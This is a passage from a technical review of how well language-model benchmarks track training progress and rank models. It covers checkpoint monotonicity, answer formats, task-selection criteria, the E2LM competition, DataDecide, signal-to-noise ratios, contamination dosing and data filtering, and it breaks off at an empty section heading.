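Twenty-one checkpoints form 210 pairs. HellaSwag's tau of 0.99 means that it puts about one pair in the wrong order, and ARC-C's 0.88 means about 13. Standard MMLU puts about 96 pairs in the wrong order, and random scores would misorder 105 on average.

MMLU does poorly despite having more questions than any other benchmark in the table, because after 210 billion tokens the models still scored less than one point above the 25% expected from guessing. A low score matters less on GSM8K, where guessing rarely gives the right answer. The models solved only 4% of its problems, but the rise from 0% is clear, and tau reaches 0.74. The models had clearly learned COPA, but it has only 100 questions, so the score varies by about two points from seed to seed,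 which is enough to change the order of neighbouring checkpoints.

Scores vary less between seeds than the usual margin of error suggests. On HellaSwag, one model's score has a standard error of 0.47 points (a 95% confidence interval of ±0.93), while the standard deviation between seeds is only 0.21. As in the building-model study, every model answered the same questions, so a tester who used the confidence interval to compare neighbouring checkpoints would dismiss many real differences.

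### Two formats for the same questions

The two MMLU rows use identical questions, and one has almost perfect monotonicity while the other has almost none. Only the format differs.

The standard format is multiple choice. The prompt starts with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on some subject, followed by five solved examples, the new question, its four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The evaluation program looks up the probability the model gives each of the four letters as the next token and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer.

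In the cloze format, the prompt contains solved examples in the same style, followed by the question and the word "Answer:", but doesn't list the options. The program appends the text of each of the four options separately, calculates the probability the model assigns to that text, and takes the most probable one as the answer.

For a question about which planet is closest to the Sun, a model succeeds in the cloze format if it assigns "Mercury" a higher probability as the continuation than "Venus", "Mars" or "Saturn". In the multiple-choice format, it must also match "Mercury" to its letter in the prompt and infer that the answer should be a letter. A model early in training may have learned the fact but not these two additional skills.

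The cloze format is biased toward short answers because each additional token lowers an answer's total probability. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each and another has a single token with a probability of 0.3. The first option's total is only 0.25, so the second is chosen, even though the model gave each token in the first a higher probability. To correct for this, *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), a project to build training text in many languages, divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. For harder tests, it compares how much the question raises each answer's probability, which also prevents common phrases from being chosen just because they are common.

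Madaan and colleagues then trained a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, for much longer. Its standard MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and was higher than its cloze score from then on. Fully trained large models also score higher in the standard format. Llama 3 70B, for example, scores 78.7% in the standard format and 60.6% in the cloze format. Across 70 models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.92.

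A benchmark's working range on the calibration curve therefore depends on both its questions and its format. A tester with only the standard scores would have seen them stay low for a long time and then jump, and might have concluded that the 13-billion-parameter model suddenly acquired knowledge at 800 billion tokens. The cloze results make it more likely that the model's knowledge grew steadily and that it learned late in training to express that knowledge by choosing a letter. Madaan and colleagues recommend the cloze format for comparing models early in training. The format is a poor choice for strong models, since Llama 3 70B evidently knows more than its cloze score of 60.6% indicates.

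### Right answers or probabilities

For multiple-choice questions, the continuous metric in this study is an answer's share of the total probability given to all options. For free-answer questions, it is the negative log-likelihood of the reference answer, which should fall as the model improves. Such metrics can show progress before any answer changes. With these metrics, tau rises from 0.79 to 0.98 on HumanEval, where one problem is worth 0.6 points, and from 0.56 to 0.90 on COPA.

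The continuous metric is less monotonic on GSM8K and AGIEval, although a table caption in the paper says it is more monotonic on every benchmark. The AGIEval result means little, because the models were close to guessing and neither metric showed much of a trend. The drop in monotonicity on GSM8K, from 0.74 to 0.30, is too large to ignore. Madaan and colleagues note the exception without explaining it. Perhaps a model can get better at reaching the right number through its own working without the exact wording of the reference answer becoming more probable.

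They also report a signal-to-noise ratio, which they define as

average final score / standard deviation of the final scores between seeds

By this measure, the continuous metric, probability, has a higher ratio than accuracy on every benchmark, usually by a wide margin. On HellaSwag, the ratios are 1,921 and 608. But the formula counts the points a model gets by guessing as signal. Standard MMLU is nearly useless for these models, yet it has a ratio of 52, which falls to less than 2 if we subtract the guessing score first. For probability, the same correction takes an even split between the options as zero. It reverses the order on HellaSwag, leaving about 390 for accuracy and about 230 for probability, and also on cloze MMLU. On COPA, probability still leads by 46 to 14. The case for continuous metrics is therefore strongest for small benchmarks, where each question moves the score a lot,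 and weak for large ones.

### Choosing tasks by how they respond to training

Madaan and colleagues measured benchmarks that people already trusted, but many of the tests for models in other languages were machine translations of uncertain quality. In 2024, Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* used checkpoints to decide which tests to keep. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, collected 185 tasks in nine languages, from Chinese and French to Swahili and Telugu. It trained 49 models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens in one language, and scored them at regular intervals. The work took 73,000 hours of processor time. The company kept 96 tasks and named the collection FineTasks.

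It judged each task by four criteria, which Penedo and colleagues turned into exact rules a year later.

| Criterion | How it is measured | Requirement in 2024 | Requirement in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Spearman's correlation between training step and score, averaged over models | at least 0.5 | at least 0.5 |
| Low noise | average score divided by the standard deviation between four differently seeded models | above 20 | at least 20 |
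| Better than guessing | best final score minus the guessing score | above guessing | at least 3 standard deviations |
| Consistent ranking | Kendall's tau between the rankings of the models at successive checkpoints | no fixed value | reported, but not required |

Both versions exempt tasks with free-form answers from the noise rule, because few of these tasks would pass and the developers wanted at least one in each language. The versions also calculate the noise ratio slightly differently, with the 2024 version dividing the average score at the end of training by the average noise and the 2025 version averaging the ratios calculated at every step.

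The monotonicity rule is lenient. A Spearman correlation of 0.5 typically corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.35, so about one pair of checkpoints in three is in the wrong order. Over 30 or so checkpoints, that is easily enough to rule out pure chance, but it is far from a curve that never drops. The noise ratio has the flaw described above, since a four-option test on which every model guesses would pass if its scores varied by only one point. The guessing rule is meant to catch such cases, but sometimes it barely does. The French version of ARC has a comfortable noise ratio of 30, but its best model finished only 3.3 standard deviations above guessing.

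Penedo and colleagues tested 197 tasks and kept 84. They write that every task had to meet all the requirements, but their table for Chinese includes a part of AGIEval with a monotonicity of 0.46. They dropped ranking consistency as a requirement because they could not find a reliable threshold. Their results show, though, that a benchmark can register each model's improvement and still be useless for deciding which model is better. The Arabic version of Belebele, a reading test, has a monotonicity of 0.61 and a noise ratio of 58, both well above the limits. Its ranking consistency is only 0.13, so the order of the models at one checkpoint was almost no guide to their order at the next. The Arabic version of HellaSwag has a monotonicity of 0.80 and a ranking consistency of 0.97.

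The experiment also showed that a test that works in one language may not work in another. XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, met the criteria in six of the seven languages Hugging Face tried, but failed in Chinese. The company tested four Chinese implementations before it found a reliable one, which was the only one written by native speakers. In Thai, every reasoning task was too noisy.

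Several later projects adopted this approach. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a study of multilingual training text, selects benchmarks for monotonic improvement, low noise between seeds and consistent ranking. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) extended the list to seven criteria for HPLT-e, a European evaluation suite. Their main additions concern prompt wording. Each of their 127 tasks has three to seven prompts written by people, and they want scores to differ little between prompts and the best prompt to stay the best throughout training. They call frequent changes of the best prompt a "prompt lottery". Of the 127 tasks, 26 remained, and two of the nine languages, Basque and Galician, dropped out, partly because scores did not rise steadily with training. MultiSynt, an online dashboard that follows training runs in four languages, lets users show only the tasks that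 pass similar criteria.

### A competition to build better curves

*NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, invited teams to submit tests of scientific knowledge that give useful readings within the first 200 billion tokens of training. The organisers trained models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Every size came in two designs, one with more layers and one with wider layers. Half of the training text was educational web pages, and the rest was mostly program code and mathematics. The organisers also trained one model on ordinary web text alone.

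A submission's total score was

0.5 × signal quality + 0.1 × ranking consistency + 0.4 × scientific compliance

*Signal quality* is the average of two numbers. The first is Spearman's correlation between checkpoint and score, with negative values counted as zero. The second measures smoothness. It is the average absolute correlation between the series of scores and copies of itself shifted by one checkpoint, two checkpoints, and so on up to a quarter of the series. Because smoothness counts regardless of direction, a benchmark whose scores fell smoothly throughout training could still have up to half the maximum signal quality.

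For *ranking consistency*, the organisers noted which of the two designs did better on average between 100 and 200 billion tokens, then counted how often it also led at later checkpoints, up to a trillion tokens. A benchmark of pure noise would score about 0.5. *Scientific compliance* is the average lead of a science-trained model over a web-trained model of the same size and design, or zero if the web-trained model did better. This comparison adds a second graded series, in which the type of training text changes but the amount stays the same.

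The table shows how some existing benchmarks performed. All rows come from the organisers except the one for MMLU-Pro in cloze format, which comes from a team called Shaikespear. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU.

| Benchmark | Signal quality | Ranking consistency | Scientific compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, cloze format | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
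| SciQ (science questions) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| HellaSwag | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| MMLU, standard format | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| MMLU-Pro, organisers' version | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Madaan and colleagues found an effect of format in one family of models, and it appears here in another. The cloze format roughly triples the signal quality of MMLU and moves MMLU-Pro from near the bottom of the organisers' ranking to above everything in it. The standard format starts to work after different amounts of training in different models. It took 800 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, but one of the 3-billion-parameter models began to score clearly above the others on standard MMLU at about 180 billion. Yagoubi and colleagues did not investigate why, but their training text was richer in educational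 material.

HellaSwag's scores climb almost without a dip, giving it the best curve in the competition. But its compliance is zero, because the scores climb equally for a model trained on science and one trained on ordinary web pages. A tester who looked only at monotonicity would have chosen it as the best test of scientific knowledge. SciQ's curve is also smooth, but a model can do well on it by copying, since the right answer appears word for word in the accompanying text for 82% of its questions. Both results support the organisers' decision to give compliance so much weight.

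Compliance also has weaknesses. MATH has the highest compliance of all the benchmarks the organisers tested, but its scores followed training too loosely to be of much use for comparing checkpoints. Ranking consistency is hard to interpret when the two designs are equally good. On cloze MMLU, the design that led at 200 billion tokens stayed ahead at every later checkpoint for the smallest and largest models, but only 51% of the time for the 1-billion-parameter models. That may be because the benchmark is noisy or because the two designs have the same ability.

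### The winning methods and their disagreement

In all, 128 teams registered and 12 submitted at least one working entry. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), a retrospective by the organisers and the winners, describes three teams' methods.

Team Morai started from cloze MMLU and changed the metric and the questions. It scored each question by the log-probability of the right answer minus the average log-probability of the wrong ones. The team then compared each right answer's probability at the first and last available checkpoints, averaged the gain over six models, and kept the half of the questions with the largest gains. Its total score was 0.801.

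Team Noor also filtered MMLU. It automatically kept questions from subjects such as mathematics and physics. For questions from other sciences, it asked a language model five times whether each one was truly scientific and kept only those approved all five times. The team scored each question by the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. It then fitted a straight line to each question's scores across the checkpoints and discarded questions whose line did not slope upwards.

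Team Shaikespear mainly searched for better material. Its best result, 0.76, came from SciKnowEval, an existing collection. A new set of university exam questions scored a total of only 0.35. The team suspects that many questions relied on notation explained elsewhere in the exam, and that the set mixed easy questions, which the models learned quickly, with hard ones that they never learned. Such a mixture produces the early plateau expected under item response theory when a test has few questions of medium difficulty.

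Shaikespear also tried a likelihood metric, the average log-probability per token of the right answer. On MMLU-Pro it did worse than plain accuracy, with a total of 0.63 against 0.75. But the organisers conclude in the same retrospective that metrics based on the model's confidence were consistently better than accuracy at detecting gradual learning.

Part of the disagreement arises because the metrics measure different things. Morai and Noor measure how far the right answer is ahead of the wrong ones. Shaikespear's metric does not include the wrong answers, so it rises whenever a model gets better at predicting scientific prose in general, including false prose. A web-trained model also improves in this way, which would explain why compliance fell from 0.54 to 0.37, but not why signal quality fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Madaan and colleagues found that the likelihood of the reference answer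 alone worked badly on GSM8K, as we would expect from this explanation, but very well on HumanEval, which it does not explain.

The evidence for the organisers' conclusion is also weaker than it appears, because the competition does not show that confidence is a better metric than accuracy when the questions stay the same. Morai scored 0.72 with its new metric on all the original questions, the same as ordinary accuracy on cloze MMLU. Discarding questions raised its score to 0.801. Noor shows that its margin gives a smoother curve than accuracy, but on questions it had selected by that margin.

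### When a rising curve is built in

Selecting questions by their learning curves is circular if researchers then test the question set on the same models. If the score on every question trends upward across those models, the average score must too, whatever the questions measure.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model learns nothing about 10,000 questions, and each question's score varies randomly across 20 checkpoints with a standard deviation of σ. If we fit a line to each question's scores, about half of the lines will slope upwards by chance. If we then average the scores of only those 5,000 questions, the average rises in nearly a straight line, by about 0.6σ in total, because we selected questions whose random variation happened to trend upwards. The remaining noise at each checkpoint is only σ/√5,000, or 0.014σ, so Spearman's correlation between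 checkpoint order and average score will be above 0.99. The trend would vanish if we gave the same 5,000 questions to the checkpoints of a second training run, with new random variation.

Real questions are not pure noise, and there are good reasons to remove those with falling curves. For example, better models should do worse on a question with a wrong answer key. Cloze MMLU also had a signal quality of 0.96 before filtering, so improving signal quality could add at most 0.02 to its total score. Morai's gain came from compliance, which rose from 0.4 to 0.6. At a weight of 0.4, that increase accounts for the entire improvement of 0.08 points.

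That gain may be partly circular as well. Morai chose the questions on which the organisers' released models had improved most, and only the web-trained model was hidden. Training on science texts will really help with some of those questions, but these particular models will just have happened to do well on others. The web-trained model had no such advantage, so the selection widens the gap between it and the released models. Testing a second science-trained model, from a new run, would show how much of the gain is real.

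The organisers withheld the web-trained model and the checkpoints after 200 billion tokens so that teams could not tailor their questions to them. But they calculated signal quality, which made up half of the total score, only on checkpoints up to 200 billion tokens, which the teams already had. The later checkpoints affected only ranking consistency, which made up a tenth. No part of the total measured whether scores on the selected questions kept rising for models that had played no part in the selection. The later checkpoints also came from the same runs as the earlier ones, so any peculiarity of a run that made a question look good at 200 billion tokens could persist to a trillion. Teams could submit up to ten entries a day and see the total score each time, which also gave them some indirect information about the hidden models.

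The multilingual suites are less exposed to selection on random variation, because they select whole tasks. Scores on a task with a thousand questions vary far less by chance than scores on a single question, and there are only a few hundred tasks to choose from. Penedo and colleagues also selected tasks with one set of models, trained on existing datasets, and then used those tasks to compare new models trained on their own datasets. Oepen and colleagues report that all their models improve monotonically on the selected tasks, but this partly follows from how they selected them. In one experiment, they picked five tasks because they were informative for all three Spanish models being tested, and then compared the same three models on those tasks.

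Even with fresh models, questions that suit one part of the series may not suit another. Madaan and colleagues measured how well each question separates models, first among weaker models and then among the 14 strongest of their 70. The two sets of values were only weakly related. Some questions that every weak model got wrong separated the strong ones well, and a filter based on early checkpoints would have removed them. The values agreed much better when the researchers divided the models at random, so the difference in strength explains the mismatch. Removing the fifth of the questions that separated models least well made the curves slightly more monotonic but also shifted the average scores.

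Fixed short versions of benchmarks did worse. The same researchers tried published sets of 100 questions, chosen with item response theory to represent the full tests. On their ten training runs, tau fell from 0.99 to 0.84 on HellaSwag and from 0.74 to 0.32 on GSM8K. Hofmann and colleagues also used item response theory but chose new questions to suit each checkpoint, and they got smoother curves. This suggests that the problem is using the same small set at every level. Morai's team lists its own fixed selection as a limitation and plans to update the questions as training proceeds. The team also noticed that its filter tends to remove questions with long answers, so the filtered test covers a narrower range of material than MMLU. Readers therefore can't tell from its smoother curve whether a model is also improving on what the filter left out.

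## Experiments with models of different sizes and training data

Checkpoints from one training run have the same model size and training data. A developer choosing between two training datasets needs an evaluation whose scores reflect differences in the data, and a smooth curve across checkpoints doesn't guarantee that. Testing for this requires many separate training runs.

DataDecide is the most extensive open collection of this kind. Magnusson and colleagues combined their 25 bodies of text, or "recipes", with 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. Every model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, from 0.4 billion tokens for the smallest to 100 billion for the largest. Size and amount of training therefore rise together, and their effects cannot be separated within the series. The developers stopped training early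 for the second and third seeds of every size below 1 billion parameters.

The three blends of DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 1.7, together with the two unmixed collections, would make a calibration series with five levels. The paper ranks all 25 recipes together and gives no separate scores for the blends, but the models are public and anyone could run them. The tester would have to choose the evaluation carefully, because a larger share of DCLM-Baseline may well make a model better at everyday reasoning and worse at programming. DCLM-Baseline consists of filtered web pages, while Dolma 1.7 also contains dedicated collections of code and mathematics.

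### Predicting the order of large models from small ones

For most of the 25 recipes, nobody knows in advance which is better. Magnusson and colleagues got round this by taking a benchmark's own ranking of the billion-parameter models, averaged over three seeds, as the right answer. They then checked how often smaller models produced the same ranking:

decision accuracy = pairs of recipes ranked the same way at both sizes / all pairs of recipes

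The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and random guessing would rank about half of them correctly. Models with 150 million parameters, which took about 2% as much compute to train as the largest ones, reached a decision accuracy of about 80% on the average of ten benchmarks, or about 240 pairs ranked correctly. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau is twice the decision accuracy minus one, which here is about 0.6.

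The usual alternative is to extrapolate. A developer trains several small models on each recipe, fits a curve and reads off the predicted score of a large model. The paper's standard version has two steps:

L = A / C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here C is compute, L is the loss on the correct answers, and the other letters are constants to fit. The second formula is an S-shaped calibration curve with loss as the level. This method missed the true accuracy by 3.1 points on average, which can easily exceed the gap between two good recipes. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight variants, and none chose recipes more accurately than ranking the small models did for the same compute. This is a little surprising, because a ranking at one size can't show that one recipe will overtake another at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues often see the recipes' curves cross, but they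 find it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

Benchmarks differ greatly in how much compute they need to predict the final ranking. ARC Easy, a set of simple school science questions, predicts it with models that use a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. MMLU and the harder ARC questions also need little compute. On HellaSwag, SocialIQA (social situations) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), decision accuracy stays flat until compute passes a threshold, then climbs steadily. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, decision accuracy rises above chance only for partly trained copies of the billion-parameter models themselves.

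These flat stretches are in decision accuracy, and the scores themselves may still be rising. HellaSwag is the clearest example. It put the checkpoints of Madaan and colleagues in almost perfect order, but 150-million-parameter models rank recipes correctly on it only 74% of the time. HellaSwag scores depend strongly on the amount of training but only weakly on the choice of text, so the 25 recipes' scores are close together. In the E2LM competition, HellaSwag also failed to score science-trained models above web-trained ones.

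A partly trained model predicted the final order of the recipes about as well as a smaller, fully trained model that had used the same compute. But Magnusson and colleagues left out intermediate checkpoints when they fitted the link between compute and loss, because developers shrink the training adjustments over a run and an unfinished model has not yet benefited from the last, small ones. Checkpoints can therefore be suitable for comparing recipes when every recipe is stopped at the same point, but still be misplaced on a scale that includes finished models.

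The collection also bears on the disagreement in E2LM over likelihood metrics. For small models, the probability of the right answer predicted the later accuracy ranking at least as well as any metric that also penalised probability on wrong answers, and it did better on five of the ten benchmarks. The total probability of all the options, right and wrong, also did well. Near the full compute budget, accuracy and the margin metrics usually predicted the ranking better than both. The collection's paper suggests that total probability may reflect exposure to a benchmark's subject matter. If so, it can usefully predict the ranking without measuring the ability being tested.

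Ranking the small models by the probability they assigned to the right answer, instead of by accuracy, raised decision accuracy from near chance to 80% on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks unless the researchers also ranked the large models by probability.

### Signal and noise

Why can some benchmarks rank recipes early while others can't? Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose an explanation with two parts:

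signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of a model's last few checkpoints / their average score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The signal comes from a group of models trained with similar compute, and the noise from the end of a single run. For example, CommonsenseQA and MMLU spread the models almost equally, with signals of 0.056 and 0.054, but the noise is 0.01 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU. Their signal-to-noise ratios are therefore roughly 6 and 14. This definition also avoids the flaw in Madaan and colleagues' ratio, which counted points from guessing as signal. Adding 25 points to every score doesn't change the differences between models, and the two averages in the ratio roughly cancel.

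Measuring how much benchmark scores vary between late checkpoints of one training run takes less compute than repeating the run. To check whether this could substitute for repeated training, the researchers trained 20 more billion-parameter models, ten with different starting parameters and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between runs also varied a lot between late checkpoints, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. A tester can therefore use late checkpoints to identify noisy benchmarks. But the two kinds of noise may still differ in size, so a tester comparing two separate runs still needs to know how much separate runs differ.

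Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. The authors picked their measure of signal from more than 20 candidates because it gave the highest correlation, which biases the reported figure upward. The bias is probably small, since an ordinary measure, the standard deviation divided by the mean, did almost as well. Individual benchmarks can still fall far from the trend, as SQuAD does in the table below.

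The paper gives two figures for its number of models, 375 in the abstract and 465 in the introduction. The itemised list in the appendix adds up to 465, and *Signal and Noise*, a blog post from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the same figure for the released data. The paper does not explain the 375. Of the 465 models, 120 are late checkpoints from four training runs. The correlation of 0.79 is based on 175 models, which cover the 25 DataDecide recipes at seven sizes each.

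Heineman and colleagues test three remedies for a poor signal-to-noise ratio. The first is to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. Keeping only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Keeping six subjects of AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a language model, raised it by 5 points. Part of these gains comes from using the same models to choose the subjects and to test the choice.

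The authors also found that 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, which they take as a sign that the ratio can detect bad questions. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven subjects on average, and of ten or more about one time in 13.

The second remedy is to average the scores of a model's last few checkpoints. When the researchers did this for both small and large models, decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Gains on single benchmarks were mostly below one percentage point, and a few scores dropped slightly. But averaging requires no extra training, so there is little reason not to do it.

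The third and by far the most effective remedy is to replace accuracy with *bits per byte*, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower is better. The table shows some results for predicting the ranking of billion-parameter models from 150-million-parameter ones. The ratios come from the billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
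|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 59.7% | 61.7% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks. However, the formula applies the same metric to small and large models, so the last column shows how well bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones, not whether either predicts how many problems the large models solve. This matters in mathematics, where DataDecide's small models could predict which large models would give the right answers higher probability, but not which would get more answers right.

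Ratios improved as the researchers added questions to a benchmark, but some benchmarks gained little beyond about a thousand. Larger benchmarks also sometimes did worse than smaller ones. A random 1,000 questions from ARC Easy ranked recipes better than all of MMLU. AutoBencher, the largest benchmark in the study with 33,000 questions, was noisier than 300 questions from ARC Easy.

The ratio also changes with the strength of the models. For larger model sizes, Heineman and colleagues measured the signal from at least eight released models of similar training compute, and the noise from the last 30 checkpoints of the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models.

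| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| SocialIQA | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Minerva MATH | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

SocialIQA separates models less well as they approach its ceiling, while MBPP is nearly useless for the smallest models and starts to work at 7 billion parameters. Each benchmark therefore has a working range, measured here by its ratio instead of its slope. The ratio depends on the group of models as much as on the benchmark. HellaSwag's ratio is 39.8 among released models of about 1.5 billion parameters but only 11.8 among DataDecide's billion-parameter models, which differ much less from one another.

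### A wide spread can be in the wrong order

A benchmark can do well on signal-to-noise ratio and decision accuracy even if it ranks the most capable model last. Suppose someone inverts the answer key of a benchmark with two options per question. A model that used to score 70% now scores 30%. The signal-to-noise ratio barely changes, because the gap between the best and worst models is the same size as before, and so is the noise. Decision accuracy doesn't change at all, because the rankings of the small and the large models have both flipped.

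Many benchmarks could rank models by a stable but irrelevant trait, such as a preference for short answers or familiarity with the website the questions came from. Both traits would differ between recipes, stay steady from one checkpoint to the next and persist as models grow. Heineman and colleagues define a useful benchmark in terms of true differences in the ability being measured, but their formula uses only scores.

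DataDecide has the same limitation. Its model sizes have a known order, but decision accuracy compares training recipes, and the only evidence about which recipe is better comes from the benchmark being tested. A high value therefore shows that the benchmark's rankings are consistent. To check whether they are correct, a tester needs to know which model should score higher before looking at the results. One way to establish this is to control the amount of one ingredient in the training data.

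### Planting test questions in the training text

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, controlled how many times specific items appeared in the training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained a second version of each on the same text with added items, including book passages, invented biographies, and benchmark questions with their answers. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and first removed matching web documents so that the counts would be accurate. The added text made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, and the models' general benchmark scores did not fall.

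The levels here apply to items rather than models, so one trained model supplies all six. Because the levels share that model's size, seed and the rest of its training, none of these can explain a difference between them.

The clearest numbers come from a recognition test, which compared the model's loss on planted items with its loss on similar items left out of the training data. For the billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the table shows how often a randomly chosen planted item had a lower loss than a left-out one. If the model recognises none of the planted items, the figure should be 0.5. The last column is for a blank control, an 8-billion-parameter model that was not trained on any of the items.

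| Copies planted | Passages from obscure books | Biographies | MMLU questions | MMLU questions, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.499 | 0.506 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.557 | 0.524 | 0.503 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.696 | 0.575 | 0.512 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.928 | 0.748 | 0.459 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.476 |

All three curves have a floor, a rise and a ceiling. The small dip for book passages between one copy and four is noise, because the blank's scores on the same passages range from 0.49 to 0.55. Judged against that variation, the test starts to detect biographies at about 4 copies, MMLU questions at about 16, and book passages above 16. As with tokens and doublings, the MMLU curve steepens if the tester counts quadruplings and flattens if they count individual copies.

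Benchmark accuracy also depends on how often the test questions appear in the training text. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA (factual questions), HellaSwag and PIQA. Larger models needed fewer copies. In the longer runs, the same number of copies had less effect on nearly every task, so the effect depends more on a question's share of the training text than on the number of copies.

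This response is a fault in benchmarks meant to measure ability. The models trained with planted questions did no better than the others on questions that the researchers had not planted, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some settings on HellaSwag, and they did worse on WinoGrande. The training had taught them particular answers, so a score on the planted questions would rise with the dose without measuring common sense.

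Results were mixed when the wording changed between training and testing. When Wei and colleagues planted WinoGrande questions in multiple-choice format and tested them in cloze format, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Models they trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions scored at chance on the originals. Paraphrased biographies worked much better. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them picked out a missing personal detail 89% of the time when it saw the rest of the biography, compared with 100% for a model trained on exact copies. The model trained on paraphrases did better than the other when given only the person's name.

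ELLie, a test of sentences with omitted words, shows how easily a tester can spoil the zero level. Models trained without any planted text scored close to zero on it. Models trained with planted text scored above 50% even on questions that had supposedly appeared zero times. This happened because many questions share their first sentence, and the random draw had assigned zero copies to some questions with the same opening and 16 to others. The authors conclude that ELLie is not useful for this purpose.

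### Removing a subject

Researchers can also vary a model's knowledge by removing training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted to know if this would keep dangerous knowledge out of models whose weights anyone can download and alter. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more scientific and instructional text. For the filtered models, they repeated some of the remaining text to reach the same total.

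The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The weak filter did the same in the main stage of training, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a second program, which restored about half of them.

The test was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of biology knowledge with four options per question, used as a harmless proxy for knowledge of weapons. Many of its questions are easy to guess without the relevant knowledge, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore gave three other models the answer options without the questions. All three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. The table separates these questions from the remaining 868.

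| Model | Removed from main stage | Removed from final stage | All questions | Guessable questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0% | 0% | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 8.4% | 5.0% | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 8.4% | 9.4% | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The benchmark passes when judged on all the questions, since scores fall as the researchers remove more text. But the order of the two filtered models comes entirely from questions that other models could answer without reading them. The weakly filtered model may do better on these because the extra biology text in the weak filter's final stage taught it what a right answer in this field tends to sound like. On the remaining questions, the strongly filtered model gets seven more right than the weakly filtered one, a difference well within chance. (The strongly filtered model's overall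 score is also about eight questions higher than its scores on the two parts imply, so its reported figures contain a small error.) The unfiltered model scores much higher than either filtered model on both kinds of question, so the benchmark does respond to that difference in knowledge.

Three levels are too few to show the shape of a curve, especially when two of them share the same main stage, and the researchers had only one model at each level. They did check whether the filter had simply produced worse models, a check that many dosing studies would benefit from. It had not, because scores on common sense and on general knowledge outside biology hardly moved. When the researchers switched from multiple choice to the cloze format, the filtered models' scores fell to the level of guessing, which suggests that much of their remaining multiple-choice score came from skill at multiple choice.

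O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain errors, then mixed the results into the final stage of training. They expected this to lower scores even further, but training filtered models on these documents often raised their scores. They suspect that the text, though wrong, made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the questions. Ranking the models by how much accurate biology text they were trained on would therefore have given a different order from the benchmark.

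The effect of the filter also depends on what information models can use during the test. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered and unfiltered models all did well. Filtering had removed facts but left reading ability intact, so all three models might score nearly the same on a test that lets them search for documents.

### Equal doses, unequal models

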